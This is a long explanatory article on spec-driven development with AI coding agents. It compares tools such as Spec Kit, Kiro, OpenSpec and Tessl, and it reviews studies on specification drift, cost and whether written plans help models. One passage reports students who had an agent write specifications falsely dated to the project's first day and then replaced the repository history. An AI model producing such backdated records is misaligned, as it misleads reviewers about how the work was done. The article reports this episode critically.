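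The analyze step relies on an instruction to stay read-only. In the command file that the developer Jan Reimes committed to one project, that instruction is "Do not modify any files". According to third-party documentation on Mintlify, the step checks for problems such as requirements that no task covers, or a plan and a task that name different technologies. The sample report there flags a password-reset story that doesn't cover expired links.

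This analysis mainly compares the documents with one another. If the developer wanted links to last one hour but all three files specify 24 hours, the analysis won't catch the error. The converge step also checks the code, but usually with the same model that wrote it. GitHub lets users switch agents within a project, so a developer could use a different agent for this step.

### Requirements, design and tasks in Kiro

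Kiro, AWS's coding tool, has a shorter chain built in. Each spec has three files, according to Kiro's October 2026 documentation. The requirements file contains user stories, which describe who wants a feature and why, and acceptance criteria, the conditions the finished software has to meet. The design file covers the architecture, data flow, error handling and testing strategy. The third file lists the tasks. In the version Böckeler tried, each task ended with the numbers of the requirements it served, so a reader could trace it back to them.

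Kiro writes acceptance criteria in EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax. As Kiro's *Feature Specs* explains, each sentence pairs a condition or event, after WHEN, with the expected behavior, after THE SYSTEM SHALL. The one-hour limit might become:

> WHEN a user opens a reset link more than one hour after the system sent it, THE SYSTEM SHALL reject the link.

The pattern requires a trigger and a response, and a sentence with both is easy to turn into a test. The pattern can't guarantee that a requirement is unambiguous, though Kiro's documentation describes such requirements that way. For example, "WHEN a user requests a reset, THE SYSTEM SHALL respond promptly" fits the pattern but leaves the model to interpret "promptly".

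Kiro's optional *Analyze Requirements* check can catch some of these problems before the design stage. It lists vague wording, missing failure cases and requirements that can't all hold at once. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), a language model first rewrites vague requirements as testable criteria. The tool then translates these into formal logic and passes them to a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements is consistent.

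Suppose one requirement keeps reset links valid for 24 hours and another, in a section on security, makes them expire after one hour. If $t$ is the hours since the system sent the link, the first requires the system to accept the link when $t \le 24$, and the second requires it to reject the link when $t > 1$. Both apply at $t = 2$, so the requirements conflict. Kiro would then ask the developer which to keep. The solver's reasoning is exact, but it applies to the model's version of the requirements, and the model may have misread them. The solver also wouldn't catch a wrong number in a requirement that doesn't conflict with any other.

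The approvals a Kiro spec goes through depend on the workflow. In the standard workflow, the user reviews the requirements, then the design, then the tasks. A design-first workflow starts from the architecture and derives requirements that it can satisfy. In Quick Spec, the user answers questions at the start, and Kiro then writes all three files without stopping for approval between them. A repository can therefore contain a complete set of documents that nobody has read.

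Kiro can run the tasks one at a time or all at once. When it runs them all, it identifies the dependencies between them and runs independent tasks in parallel. For example, it could start by creating the table for reset tokens and writing the text of the email in parallel, but the page that looks up a token would have to wait for the table.

Kiro keeps general context in steering files. By default, it generates three, covering the product, the project's structure and its technology. They serve some of the same purposes as Spec Kit's constitution, but Böckeler found that Kiro's workflow didn't seem to rely on any particular steering file, whereas Spec Kit uses its constitution throughout planning and analysis.

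### Three degrees of reliance on a specification

The tools also differ in what happens to a specification once the code exists. Böckeler identified three levels, and Piskala's guide defines the same three in more detail:

- In spec-first development, the team writes a specification before the code and uses it for the task at hand. Afterward, they may drop it or let it go out of date.
- In spec-anchored development, the team keeps the specification and updates it whenever the software's behavior changes.
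- In spec-as-source development, people edit only the specification, and a tool generates all the code from it.

Piskala considers spec-first suitable for prototypes and one-off features, and recommends spec-anchored development for most production systems. Piskala relies on automated tests derived from the specification, which fail when the code no longer matches it. Without tests or regular comparison with the code, a team can keep a specification for years without noticing that it is out of date.

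Böckeler judged both Kiro and Spec Kit to be spec-first in practice. Kiro's examples covered single tasks, and Spec Kit created a new Git branch for each specification, which suggested that the document would last only as long as the change. Both tools now better support keeping specifications. Kiro's documentation explains how to update the requirements, then the design, then the tasks as a project changes. Spec Kit has made branches optional, and GitHub asks each team to choose between freezing old specifications as a record, maintaining them as a living contract, and updating them with what the team discovers in the code. How much a team relies on its specifications is therefore largely its own decision.

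OpenSpec, another open-source tool, builds the spec-anchored approach into its folder structure. One folder describes how the system currently behaves, and another holds proposed changes. When the work on a change is done, the tool merges it into the first folder.

Tessl went furthest toward spec-as-source. In the private beta that Böckeler tried, each specification corresponded to one code file, which began with a do-not-edit comment. Piskala argues that spec-as-source eliminates drift because the team regenerates the code instead of changing it by hand. The argument is convincing for Simulink, one of the established examples in Piskala's guide, where car engineers model a control system and generate certified C code from the model.

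It is less convincing when a language model generates the code. Böckeler got different code when she ran the same Tessl specification several times. She had to make the specification more and more specific to get repeatable results. If the password-reset specification doesn't settle whether the page reveals that an address has no account, regenerating the code could change that behavior even if no one has edited the specification.

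### Following one requirement to its test

A requirement can lose part of its meaning even when each step follows from the one before it. Suppose a developer wants to stop anyone from using an emailed link to change a password after an hour.

| Stage | How the limit appears | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The EARS sentence above, about opening a link | The limit on changing the password, as opposed to opening the link |
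| Design | The table stores the time of sending; the server checks it when the new-password page loads | A second check when the user submits the new password |
| Task | "Add the expiry check to the new-password page (requirement 1.2)" | The reason for the limit |
| Test | Create a link, move the clock forward 61 minutes, open the link and expect a rejection | A user who opens the link in time but submits the form late |

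Someone could open the link after 59 minutes, leave the page open and change the password two hours later. The design satisfies the requirement, the task matches the design, and the test passes. The first sentence introduced the mistake by turning "change a password" into "open a link", and everything after it repeated the mistake. A check for missing cases might catch the problem, but a check for contradictions would find none. If the agent had instead left the expiry task off the list, the gap between the documents would be much easier to detect.

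The agent can also lose meaning by misreading a document. When Böckeler asked Spec Kit for a feature that built on existing code, the agent wrote notes during planning on the classes already there. It later mistook those notes for a specification of new classes and generated duplicates.

Each document gives the user another chance to catch such errors, but only if they read it closely. When Böckeler gave Kiro a small bug to fix, it produced four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. She found Spec Kit's files so repetitive that she would rather have reviewed the code. Kiro has since added a separate kind of spec for bugs, which records the current behavior, the expected behavior and what must stay unchanged.

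### The comparison with model-driven development

Böckeler had worked on model-driven development, an earlier attempt to generate software from descriptions. Programmers described an application in diagrams or a specialized textual language, and a generator they had built turned the description into code. She says the approach never took off for business applications because it brought too much overhead and too many constraints and worked at an awkward level of abstraction.

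Language models remove some of that overhead because they can work from ordinary English, so a team no longer has to learn a special language or build a generator. Tool makers base their case mainly on this. GitHub argues that AI makes specifications executable, and that a team can change course by updating the specification, regenerating the plan and letting the agent do the rest.

Böckeler accepts that language models reduce this overhead, but points out that model-driven development had the advantage of a specialized language that software could parse, so tools could help the author write a valid, complete and consistent specification. She worries that spec-as-source, and perhaps even spec-anchored development, could combine the inflexibility of model-driven development with the unpredictability of language models.

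Kiro's solver recovers some of the lost checking by translating the English requirements into logic, but it checks only those requirements, not the code. To test the code, Kiro's editor offers property-based testing, which tries a general rule on many generated inputs. Such a test could open links of many ages, rather than one link after 61 minutes, and check that the application rejects every link older than an hour. It would still miss the late password change unless the rule also covered submitting the form.

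Piskala cites controlled studies in which human-refined specifications cut errors in generated code by up to 50%, but says this research is at an early stage. These findings support the claim that models can make good use of ordinary language. They don't answer Böckeler's objection, because a model can make fewer errors on average and still interpret the same sentence differently on the next run.

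## How specifications are used in real projects

Spec Kit, Kiro and OpenSpec each prescribe a way of working, but a team can install any of them and work differently. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, compared the prescriptions with what people do. They coded 154 Reddit posts and comments, 99 of which concerned spec-driven development. They also interviewed 21 practitioners, of whom eight had built and released a spec-driven tool and 13 were users. Most interviewees volunteered because the subject interested them, so counts among them can show that a practice exists but can't establish how common it is.

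To get evidence that doesn't depend on self-reports, the researchers built SpecMine, a corpus of 470,795 specification files from 73,030 public GitHub repositories, with a separate collection for Kiro. Much of it is homework, copied templates and abandoned experiments, so they analyzed only 266 repositories, each with a recognized tool, at least ten GitHub stars, an open-source license and at least ten commits (saved sets of changes) to its specifications. These repositories hold 36,890 files, 78% of them from OpenSpec. The commit requirement favors teams that kept using specifications, so a team that tried Kiro for a week and gave up has no influence on the results. Kiro's requirements files appear in 12,497 repositories in the corpus but only 13 in the sample.

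### What people put in a specification

Six of the eight tool makers kept implementation detail out of the specification and left it to a design or plan, but 11 of the 13 users included it in the specification for at least some tasks. One user's team added it where they thought the agent had "very low capability", and others added facts the agent couldn't infer, such as an internal service's error codes.

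The repositories look more like the users' accounts. Agarwal and colleagues had a language model judge 1,000 files, and estimated from its labels that 77.6% of the sample's specifications contain implementation detail. In 58.2%, the detail fills a section or more. Three-quarters of the specifications with such detail name specific classes, functions, file paths, data structures or library versions. For example, a password-reset specification might include an instruction to call the existing `send_mail` function. If someone later renames that function, the instruction becomes wrong even though the software behaves as before. The researchers argue that detailed specifications therefore go out of date sooner, though they didn't measure this.

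The 77.6% figure is an estimate of what the files contain. The judge had to quote the text behind each label, and 98.3% of its quotations matched the file, but a label can be wrong even when the quotation is accurate. The judge also read each file without any accompanying design document, which affects comparisons between tools. Implementation detail filled a section or more in 88% of Spec Kit's specifications but only 40% of OpenSpec's archived changes, and part of that gap may be because OpenSpec puts design in a separate file. The 77.6% figure also doesn't show whether the detail helped the agent.

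### Who writes, reads and revises them

Nearly all the interviewees had agents draft their specifications, so their main contribution was to supply the intent and check the draft. Of the 13 users, only three read specifications in full, while six read them partially or skimmed them and four left most of the review to other agents. Those who read them in full typically worked in organizations where several colleagues reviewed specifications together.

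The repositories contain little sign that anyone besides the author read a specification. A single author made all the recorded commits to 98.3% of the specification files, and in 63% of the repositories only one person had ever changed a specification. Bots wrote 68.5% of the 1,731 comments attached to lines of a specification, and 210 of the 266 repositories had no such comments. This is good evidence that people rarely edited or annotated each other's specifications on GitHub, but colleagues may still have read them and discussed them in meetings. Finding out who approved what requires a fuller record, such as the one used in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026).

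Commit authorship can't reveal whether a person or an agent wrote a specification, because an agent often commits under its user's account. *Is This Code Mine?* (Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro, 2026) has better evidence, from a course that required students to label each commit with the agent that produced it. Agents committed 69% of the 277 specifications from 18 pairs of students. Students declared only 1% as handwritten, and the rest had no label. One prompt read, in full, "you can write the spec". These students had a week to produce 100,000 lines of code, so professionals may well take more care.

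One pair in the same course asked their agent for specifications that would appear to date from the project's first day, then replaced the repository's history. The delivered version had 22 commits adding specifications, while the original had no specifications. Pinto and colleagues caught this through GitHub's separate activity log. In an ordinary repository, a specification's earlier date is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that someone wrote it before the code.

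In Agarwal and colleagues' sample, 81.5% of specification files had a single recorded commit, but this doesn't show that people never return to a specification after writing it. Most of the sample consists of OpenSpec's archived changes, which nobody needs to revise after the work is done, and 95.4% of those had one commit. Among the files OpenSpec keeps as a description of current behavior, 47.4% had one commit and 30.2% had three or more.

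Even these counts are unreliable. The researchers' file histories restart when a file moves, and OpenSpec moves each change to the archive on completion. Developers can also squash several edits into one commit, or make a commit that only corrects a typo. To tell whether a specification is out of date, someone has to check whether the software's behavior changed while the text stayed the same.

### When people bother, and what it costs

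Few interviewees wrote a specification for every task. Some decided by the size of the task, others by how serious a mistake would be. They mostly fixed bugs by prompting the agent directly, and one said that in an emergency "there is no time for spec-driven development". The repositories fit this pattern. The language model labeled 82.0% of specifications as describing new features and 16.5% as describing fixes, including some as both. But work done without a specification leaves no file to count, so we can't tell from the labels what share of features get a specification, or why people didn't write one for the rest.

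The repositories contain no record of effort, so the evidence on time and token use comes from people's accounts. One team on Reddit compared the two ways of working and found that spec-driven runs typically used two to three times as many tokens and took about twice as long. Fourteen of the 21 interviewees raised token or model costs, and one complained that planning used 80% of the tokens. Seven reported savings in tokens and rework. Both can be true, since writing a specification takes time and tokens but may reduce rework later.

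In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) gave an agent five programming tasks with either a full specification in Spec Kit's style or a version with parts removed, for 2,700 runs in all. Cutting the specification down to a bare user story raised the cost of a run by 29.7% on average, and by 115% on one task. The acceptance scenarios, the concrete cases that the finished code must handle, were the only single section whose removal consistently mattered; without them, the agent needed 7% more turns. These figures leave out the cost of writing the specification, so a team that wrote a full one instead of a bare user story could save 23% on implementation ($1 - 1/1.297$) and still spend more in total.

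In an early trial, published by the software consultancy Scott Logic in November 2025, Colin Eberhardt tested Spec Kit with GitHub Copilot and Claude Sonnet 4.5. He removed a feature for managing racing circuits, about 1,000 lines of code, from an app he had written for his son's go-karting. He then rebuilt the feature in two parts with Spec Kit and compared the process with his usual method of short prompts and frequent testing.

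| | Spec Kit: circuits | Spec Kit: GPS | Usual method: whole feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's running time | 33.5 minutes | 23.5 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Code | 689 lines | About 300 lines | About 1,000 lines |
| Markdown documents | 2,577 lines | 2,262 lines | None |
| Eberhardt's time | 3.5 hours of review | About 2 hours of review | 15 minutes of review, 9 of testing and small fixes |

Eberhardt estimated that he was about ten times faster without Spec Kit. He spent two hours of his review on planning documents that he may not have needed to read, but even without those hours, Spec Kit was about eight times slower. The first version also failed when he ran it, because the agent had never loaded the list of circuits into a form. The specification was correct, and he couldn't see how to fix the problem by changing it, so he pasted the error into the chat.

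This was one developer using a two-month-old tool on a hobby project, and he acknowledged that he might be using it wrongly. Models have improved a lot since then. He also chose a feature he had built before so he could specify it without ambiguity. This made the test of the process cleaner, but it removed one possible benefit of writing a specification, which is working out what you want before the agent builds something else.

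### Implementation drift and spec decay

After work starts, code and specification can stop matching in two ways, which Agarwal and colleagues illustrate with a specification that says a user's session expires after 30 minutes. In implementation drift, the agent departs from the specification while implementing it, for example by setting the expiry to 60 minutes. In spec decay, later code changes make the specification out of date. This happens if the agent correctly sets 30 minutes, but the team later decides on 60, changes the code and forgets to update the document.

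In both cases, the repository ends up with 30 in the specification and 60 in the code. A test derived from the specification fails in both, and an agent comparing the two files finds the same mismatch. But drift requires a change to the code, while decay requires a change to the specification, so a tool that always corrected the code would undo the team's decision in cases of decay. Neither file shows which expiry time the team wants now. The commit history might help if it shows that someone deliberately changed 30 to 60, but it might equally show that an agent made the change during other work and nobody noticed.

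Fourteen of the 21 interviewees had seen code and specification diverge. Eight described agents departing from the specification, and seven described specifications becoming outdated. A small change can affect many features, each with its own document. Skipping specifications for urgent fixes probably makes this worse, because developers change the code without updating the specification.

A stale document does more harm when agents read it. A developer may remember that sessions now last 60 minutes, but an agent starting a new task may treat the 30 minutes still in the document as an instruction. *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) describes this cycle and points out that a passing test suite doesn't guarantee that the specification and code agree. The tests may not cover the point, or the agent that misread the specification may have written them too. If the requirement is vague, such as sessions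 expiring "after a reasonable time", 30 and 60 minutes both comply, so a check would find no disagreement.

Some interviewees scheduled agents to look for mismatches between the specification and the code, or ran end-to-end tests on every change. One tool maker had a verification command that worked about half the time. Even if it always worked, a person would still have to decide whether to correct the specification or the code.

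### Refactoring against a frozen specification

A team can settle that question in advance by declaring that the specification is right. Abenhaïm (2026), in *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent*, did this for a difficult change to a coding agent that runs inside VS Code and has 717,725 lines of code. The existing code assumed that a panel stayed open while the model was answering. Abenhaïm wanted users to be able to close and reopen the panel without losing or repeating any of the answer. No existing test covered this behavior.

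Abenhaïm's agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote a specification from his request. In 14 further sessions, it compared the specification with the source code and corrected any errors it found. The number of files it expected to change grew from 110 to 160 as it found more dependencies. Abenhaïm froze the specification when the agent found nothing to correct in the fourteenth session, after roughly eight hours of refining. The agent then wrote the code in under two and a half hours and fixed the errors found by the compiler and unit tests. Finally, it checked the code against the frozen specification in 17 sessions, stopping after it found no defects in two consecutive sessions.

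By this count, the agent corrected 201 defects before anyone ran the program, about 85 in the specification and 116 in the code. A software fault lost some of the records, so 25 of the 85 are estimates. The whole operation took three days and cost $2,430 in model use. The main change touched 189 files, 29 more than planned in the specification. Abenhaïm saw no bugs on the first run or in about 30 later sessions, and the application's older tests still passed.

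The case shows that an agent can keep a large change consistent with a written reference, at least once, and that repeated checks can find many faults that a single check misses. But the defect counts are a poor guide to when to stop checking. The twelfth, thirteenth and fourteenth checks of the code found four defects each, which might have suggested that few remained, but the fifteenth found ten. The agent also did all the counting, so its count of 201 includes any false alarms and leaves out any defects it missed.

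Freezing the specification means that the code must change when the two disagree, but the later checks would also have enforced any misunderstanding left in the specification. Abenhaïm only skimmed the first version, and nobody reviewed the code, so his 30 sessions of use are the main evidence that the agent understood his request. He also notes that he tried the method on one task, without a comparison, and reported the results himself. His company makes the agent, and outsiders can't repeat the work because the code is private.

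### Whether specifications make agents more reliable

Abenhaïm's confidence is typical of people who use specifications regularly. Agarwal and colleagues classified 18 of their 21 interviewees as reporting more reliable work from agents. Users said they debugged less and gave agents longer tasks with less supervision. Dissenters included one person who found direct prompting "way better" and a team on Reddit that had used the method for months and "couldn't prove it improved the code".

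The 18 reports are hard to interpret because the people who gave them adopted specifications while models were improving quickly. Someone who began writing specifications in late 2025 and looked back in the summer of 2026 would probably have seen fewer mistakes even without them. One interviewee attributed the gain largely to the models. Separating the two effects would require comparing results with and without specifications, using the same tasks and the same model.

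Repository statistics have a similar weakness. In *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*, Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026) scored the specifications of 114 projects for qualities such as clarity and completeness. Bug fixes made up 11.8% of commits in the top third of projects and 20.4% in the bottom third. But the top third also had a median of 12.5 contributors, compared with three in the bottom third, and larger teams may differ in many other ways. The researchers identified fixes by the opening words of commit messages, so teams' labeling habits also affect the result. Direct measures of bug and vulnerability density gave mixed results, and the researchers treat the associations as hypotheses to test.

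Most controlled experiments have tested agents working alone. In Smékal's runs, removing parts of the specification had no credible effect on how often the agent solved the task. But the agent solved four of the five tasks at least 98% of the time, which left almost no room for a specification to help. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs, though it tested general project instructions, not specifications for a task.

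Specifications seem to matter more on longer jobs. *CodeSpec* (2026) found that removing specifications that a program could run as checks cut an agent's pass rate from 70.7% to 62.6%. This supports giving agents executable specifications, but it doesn't show how much a Markdown file helps.

### The document or the thinking behind it

Agarwal and colleagues suggest another explanation for the reported gains. The gains may come mostly from the developer having to state the goals before handing over the work, and little from the agent having a specification. If so, anything that made the developer think first, including a plan mode, would work equally well.

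Some of their interviews fit this. One participant said that writing a specification "clarifies the objective even to yourself". Others noticed gaps in their own intentions when they read the agent's draft. In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), a developer describes using AI during design as "a kind of rubber duck", a reference to programmers' habit of explaining a problem aloud to a toy. This helped the developer see mistakes "even if I don't need or trust the answers". Eberhardt's trial fits too, since he already knew exactly what he wanted and saw no benefit.

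The main evidence against the hypothesis comes from *SpecFirst* (2026), in which one agent explored how a program should behave and wrote a specification, and another built the program from it. Every model tested had a higher pass rate this way than when building the program directly. No developer had clarified anything, so the gain must have come from the exploration and the document that recorded it. Clarification and the document could both help, and the document may matter most when there is a lot of behavior to discover and remember.

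Agarwal and colleagues propose an experiment to separate them. Developers would work on the same tasks under three conditions:

- The developer writes a specification and gives it to the agent.
- The developer writes a specification, but the agent never sees it.
- The developer writes no specification.

$G$, $W$ and $N$ are the shares of tasks that succeed when the specification is given to the agent, written but withheld, and never written. $W - N$ estimates the effect of stating the goals, and $G - W$ estimates the effect of handing over the document. Suppose $N$ is 50%, $W$ is 65% and $G$ is 67% (these numbers are invented). Then 15 points of the 17-point gain would come from the thinking the developer did to write the specification. If $W$ were 52% instead, nearly all the gain would come from the document. Repeating the experiment with newer models would show whether either effect shrinks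 as models improve.

The withheld condition would be hard to run well. The developer still has to prompt the agent, and someone who has just written a specification could type most of it into the chat. The experiment would need to limit the length of prompts, or at least record what they contained. It would also need to define what counts as writing the specification, since in practice the agent usually drafts the text. For example, a developer who reads the draft and changes "24 hours" to "one hour" has stated a goal, but one who types "you can write the spec" and skims the result has stated almost nothing.

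Researchers have begun to run controlled studies with people. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), 72 participants programmed with ChatGPT-4o, and two of the groups had to update their specifications before revising their code. To test the goal-stating hypothesis, an experiment also has to withhold some of the specifications from the model.

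## Written plans and the planning a model does internally

Specifications may help mainly because they make developers think before handing over the work. Plans may help models in a similar way, since asking an agent for a plan makes it explore the code and choose an approach before it edits anything. If a model already does this without being asked, the written plan may do little to improve its work.

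### Where the planning takes place

An agent's planning can take three forms. The written plan is the document the user reads and approves. Reasoning is text the model generates before a tool call or reply, in which it can compare options and decide what to do next. Habits are tendencies the model learned in training, such as looking for every use of a function before changing it.

In the password-reset example, the agent might write in its plan that it will reuse the existing mail function. In its reasoning, the model may have considered writing a new function instead. It may also have read the newsletter code first, out of habit, without producing any text that explains why.

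The user therefore sees only part of the planning. The prompt that Ronacher found in Claude Code in December 2025 told the model to include only its recommended approach in the plan, not all the alternatives. The reasoning text that Anthropic and OpenAI return is also an incomplete record. Zechner (2025) notes in *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent* that it doesn't represent what happens behind the scenes. A model's habit may show up only as a pattern in its tool calls.

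### How training on whole tasks teaches planning

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to plan even if the training never requires a plan. When the reward depends mainly on whether the tests pass at the end, as Laguna's does, any habit that makes passing more likely tends to become more common.

As an invented example, suppose a model passes a task's tests 60% of the time when it first looks for other uses of a function, and 30% of the time when it starts editing immediately. If it starts each way half the time, the average reward is 0.45. Attempts that look first have an average advantage of $0.60 - 0.45 = 0.15$, and the others have $0.30 - 0.45 = -0.15$. Over many tasks, the model learns to look first more often, although nobody told it to and the reward doesn't directly measure it.

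The same process can favor breaking a job into steps or running the tests after each change, and it also shapes the model's reasoning. But it can only teach what the tests reward. A model can learn to check how a mail function works, because the tests often depend on such details, but it can't learn from them that a particular clinic wants its reset links to expire after an hour.

KAT-Coder's developers warn that these habits can also depend on the harness. The developers of Qwen3-Coder-Next, another coding model, collected training runs from several harnesses. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) reports that models trained on runs from one popular harness, OpenHands, did poorly in another.

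### What a written plan adds in DCAS

Thangarajah and colleagues tested how much a written plan helps a model and whether training can replace the plan. Explicit planning, in their terms, means writing a plan before starting the work. Implicit planning is how a model organizes its work from turn to turn, including when it stops exploring and how it recovers from failures. Their software, DCAS, translates messages between a harness and its model, so they could run Claude Code with models from other companies.

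Their main model was Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small open model. They gave it 500 real GitHub issues from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, with up to 100 turns to fix each one. It solved 42.8% with no plan and 48.2% when it first wrote a plan of at most eight steps and then followed it. With plans from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model, it solved 57.8%.

The 15-point gain shows that a good plan can help a weaker model a lot. Thangarajah and colleagues attribute the gain solely to the quality of the plan, but producing a plan of that quality includes much of the work of solving the problem. Sonnet could explore the code for up to 500 turns before writing the plan, which could give Qwen the location of the fault and a way to fix it.

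In most plan modes, the same model writes and carries out the plan, so Qwen's own plans are the better comparison. They added 5.4 points, or 27 issues, though some of that gain may come from the extra exploration. Qwen3-Coder-30B also doesn't generate reasoning before it acts, so the planning turn may have been its main opportunity to reason about the problem. A model that reasons before each step would probably gain less. Two other open models, which their developers had already trained on agents' runs, gained only 2.0 and 2.4 points from their own plans in Claude Code.

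A stronger planner didn't always write more useful plans. Claude Opus 4.5 was more capable than Sonnet 4.5, but with Opus's plans Qwen solved only 54.2% or 56.0% of the issues, depending on a setting. Thangarajah and colleagues suggest that Opus's plans may have been too demanding for a small model, or that Claude Code's prompts may have suited Sonnet better.

### How DCAS trains planning into the model

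The researchers then tried to build the planning into Qwen itself. They had GLM-4.7, another open model, plan and fix a different set of GitHub issues inside Claude Code. They kept the 576 runs that produced a correct fix and trained Qwen to imitate them, a method called supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning instead rewards a model's own attempts. One version of Qwen learned from the planning turns alone, and the other from both planning and execution.

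| Version of Qwen3-Coder-30B | Solved without a plan | Solved with its own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.8% | 48.2% |
| Trained on planning turns | 53.8% | 53.2% |
| Trained on planning and execution | 52.8% | 55.8% |

Both versions did much better than the original even without writing a plan. This is more surprising for the first version, because the planning turns it learned from contain no code changes. It presumably learned how to explore a project and divide up the work. Writing a plan gave it no further benefit, perhaps because its training included no examples of a model using one.

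The second version improved by 13 points in total. It gained ten of those points without writing a plan, and the plan added the other three, compared with 5.4 for the original model. In this harness, training made the written plan less important to the model, but the plan was still useful.

Thangarajah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may come from training on successful work of any kind. To test this, they would need to train another version on execution alone. The gain also carried over only partly to other harnesses. Without a plan, the second version gained 10.0 points in Claude Code, where the training runs came from, but only 1.6 in OpenCode and 3.8 in mini-swe-agent.

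Mini-swe-agent has about 100 lines of code and no planning phase. A strong frontier model still solves more than 74% of the benchmark with it, so the best models seem able to organize this kind of work with little support from the harness.

### The plan-first prompt in SlopCodeBench

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of asking stronger models to plan. The benchmark has 36 programming problems divided into 196 stages. At each stage the agent gets new requirements and has to extend its own earlier code, so a poor early design can make later stages harder. Hidden tests check the result.

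The baseline prompt only asked the agent to solve the problem. The plan-first prompt told it to plan before coding, write a simple solution, check it and then improve the code. It also included style rules, such as avoiding heavy nesting. The anti-slop prompt had similar style rules but no instruction to plan. The table gives the results in that order.

| Measure | GPT-5.3 Codex | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
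|---|---|---|---|
| Stages passing every test (%) | 11.2 / 8.2 / 11.2 | 10.7 / 9.7 / 9.2 | 14.8 / 8.2 / 9.2 |
| Stages passing the core tests (%) | 60.7 / 62.2 / 57.1 | 62.8 / 63.3 / 61.2 | 66.8 / 67.3 / 63.3 |
| Complexity in overly complex functions (%) | 64 / 55 / 42 | 51 / 39 / 28 | 49 / 29 / 21 |
| Cost per stage ($) | 0.66 / 0.68 / 0.73 | 0.72 / 0.83 / 0.90 | 1.51 / 1.61 / 1.68 |

With the plan-first prompt, all three models passed every test at fewer stages (16 instead of 29 for GPT-5.5), though they did slightly better on the core tests, which cover behavior that the requirements state or show. The code was cleaner at first, but the prompt did little to slow its decline as the project grew.

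The anti-slop prompt had no planning step but reduced complexity further on every model, so the cleaner code should not be credited to planning. That prompt also accounts for most of GPT-5.5's drop in perfect results, which suggests that the style rules or the extra instructions caused much of the loss. Planning may have helped with the core tests, but the gains there were at most 1.5 points, or three stages.

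This also wasn't a test of a plan mode. Nobody reviewed or approved a plan, and the agent could edit from the start. Orlanski and colleagues say the prompt requires a written plan, but it only tells the agent to plan, which a reasoning model could do without writing anything for a user.

### The case against a separate mode

GPT-5.5 came out in the first half of 2026, and DCAS used even older models. Some evidence about later models comes from features that toolmakers have removed. Amp, a coding agent, dropped its to-do list in January 2026. According to Amp's *TODOs Are Done*, the agent could keep track of its own work with Claude Opus 4.5, and writing the list took time and used tokens. Anthropic now provides Claude Code's to-do tools by default only to Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models, because newer ones track multi-step work without a written list. Neither company's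 explanation includes test results, and a to-do list is different from a plan written for a user to approve.

Amp also had a plan mode, but Ronacher wrote in December 2025 that the company was removing it. Amp's *News* (2026), a dated list of changes, has no entry for the removal, so the company's reasons have to be inferred from its other decisions. In January 2026, it introduced a mode that "thinks for longer, plans more, and needs you less". In Amp's *Episode 9* (2026), a podcast from the same month, co-creator Thorsten Ball said that developers could now give a model a goal instead of one small task at a time.

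Amp's *Frequently Ignored Feedback* rejects adding approval for individual edits because such approval stops the agent from improving its first draft by running the compiler and tests. This objection is weaker against plan approval, since the agent can edit freely once the user accepts the plan. However, the agent can't test a change while it is planning.

Mario Zechner left plan mode out of pi, the minimal agent he built, because he thinks it is usually enough to tell the agent to think the problem through with the user without changing any files. If the plan needs to last, the agent can write it to a file that the user can edit and keep with the code. He also wants to see which files the agent read and which it missed, and he complains that Claude Code's subagents hide this.

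Ronacher similarly wonders why he can't just ask the model to plan with him. When he examined Claude Code's plan mode, he concluded that a short prompt could reproduce most of it, apart from the approval dialog. He noticed little difference in how the agent used its tools.

Neither man objects to written plans, but both want more control over them than Claude Code gave. Amp's *Appendix to the Owner's Manual* still suggests asking for a plan without code. Without a plan mode, the user loses the harness's help in preventing edits. Pi runs without permission checks, so a request not to edit is only an instruction unless the user also restricts the agent's tools.

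A coding agent may not produce a plan every time a user asks for one. In *Is "Plan Mode" removed from the IDE?*, a forum thread about Google's Antigravity, one user could no longer find the plan button and said that asking for a plan didn't always work. Another user wanted to turn off the agent's occasional unprompted planning because their prompts already contained a plan.

### The case for a plan that people read

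Even a model that plans well may lack information about what the user wants. In a July 2026 talk, *Think Harder*, Ball advised developers to ask themselves how the model is supposed to know what they mean. His solution is to put the missing information in the prompt, including constraints that only he knows.

This works when the developer knows in advance what to include, but a plan can help when they don't. For example, a developer who notices and corrects the "24 hours" in a password-reset plan gives the agent information it couldn't have found by exploring the code or thinking longer.

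In its April 2026 note on Opus 4.7, copied in Releasebot's *Ampcode Updates & Release Notes* (2026), Amp describes what can happen without such a correction. It says the previous model would often fill the gaps in a vague task, make a plan and start working. Sometimes this helped, but the model could also end up "confidently solving a nearby problem". Better planning wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because a model can make a good plan for the wrong problem.

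Anthropic also separates the two uses in how it handles to-do lists. Developers can turn the to-do list tools back on for newer models, but Anthropic recommends this only if their application logs the list or displays it as a progress report. The list is then for people, since the model no longer needs it. Claude Code has kept its plan mode.

Advice on when to use plan modes mostly concerns the user's needs. UCSB Library's *Planning*, a workshop guide, recommends them for refining instructions, resolving ambiguities and redirecting overeager agents. xAI recommends them for unclear requirements and high-impact restructuring, but not for obvious bug fixes. Cursor suggests them for complex features where the user wants to approve the approach first. A more capable model might resolve some ambiguities by reading the code, but it would still have to guess at preferences nobody had written down.

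A plan can also influence its reader for the worse. Kellogg (2026), in *Plan Mode Is A Trap*, argues that plan mode feels good but leads people into complexity. A developer who asked for a simple password reset might approve a polished plan that adds an audit log and an administrator's page they would not have thought to request. The plan would then have changed what the developer wanted, and the agent could build too much even if it followed the plan perfectly.

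## How closely agents follow a plan they are given

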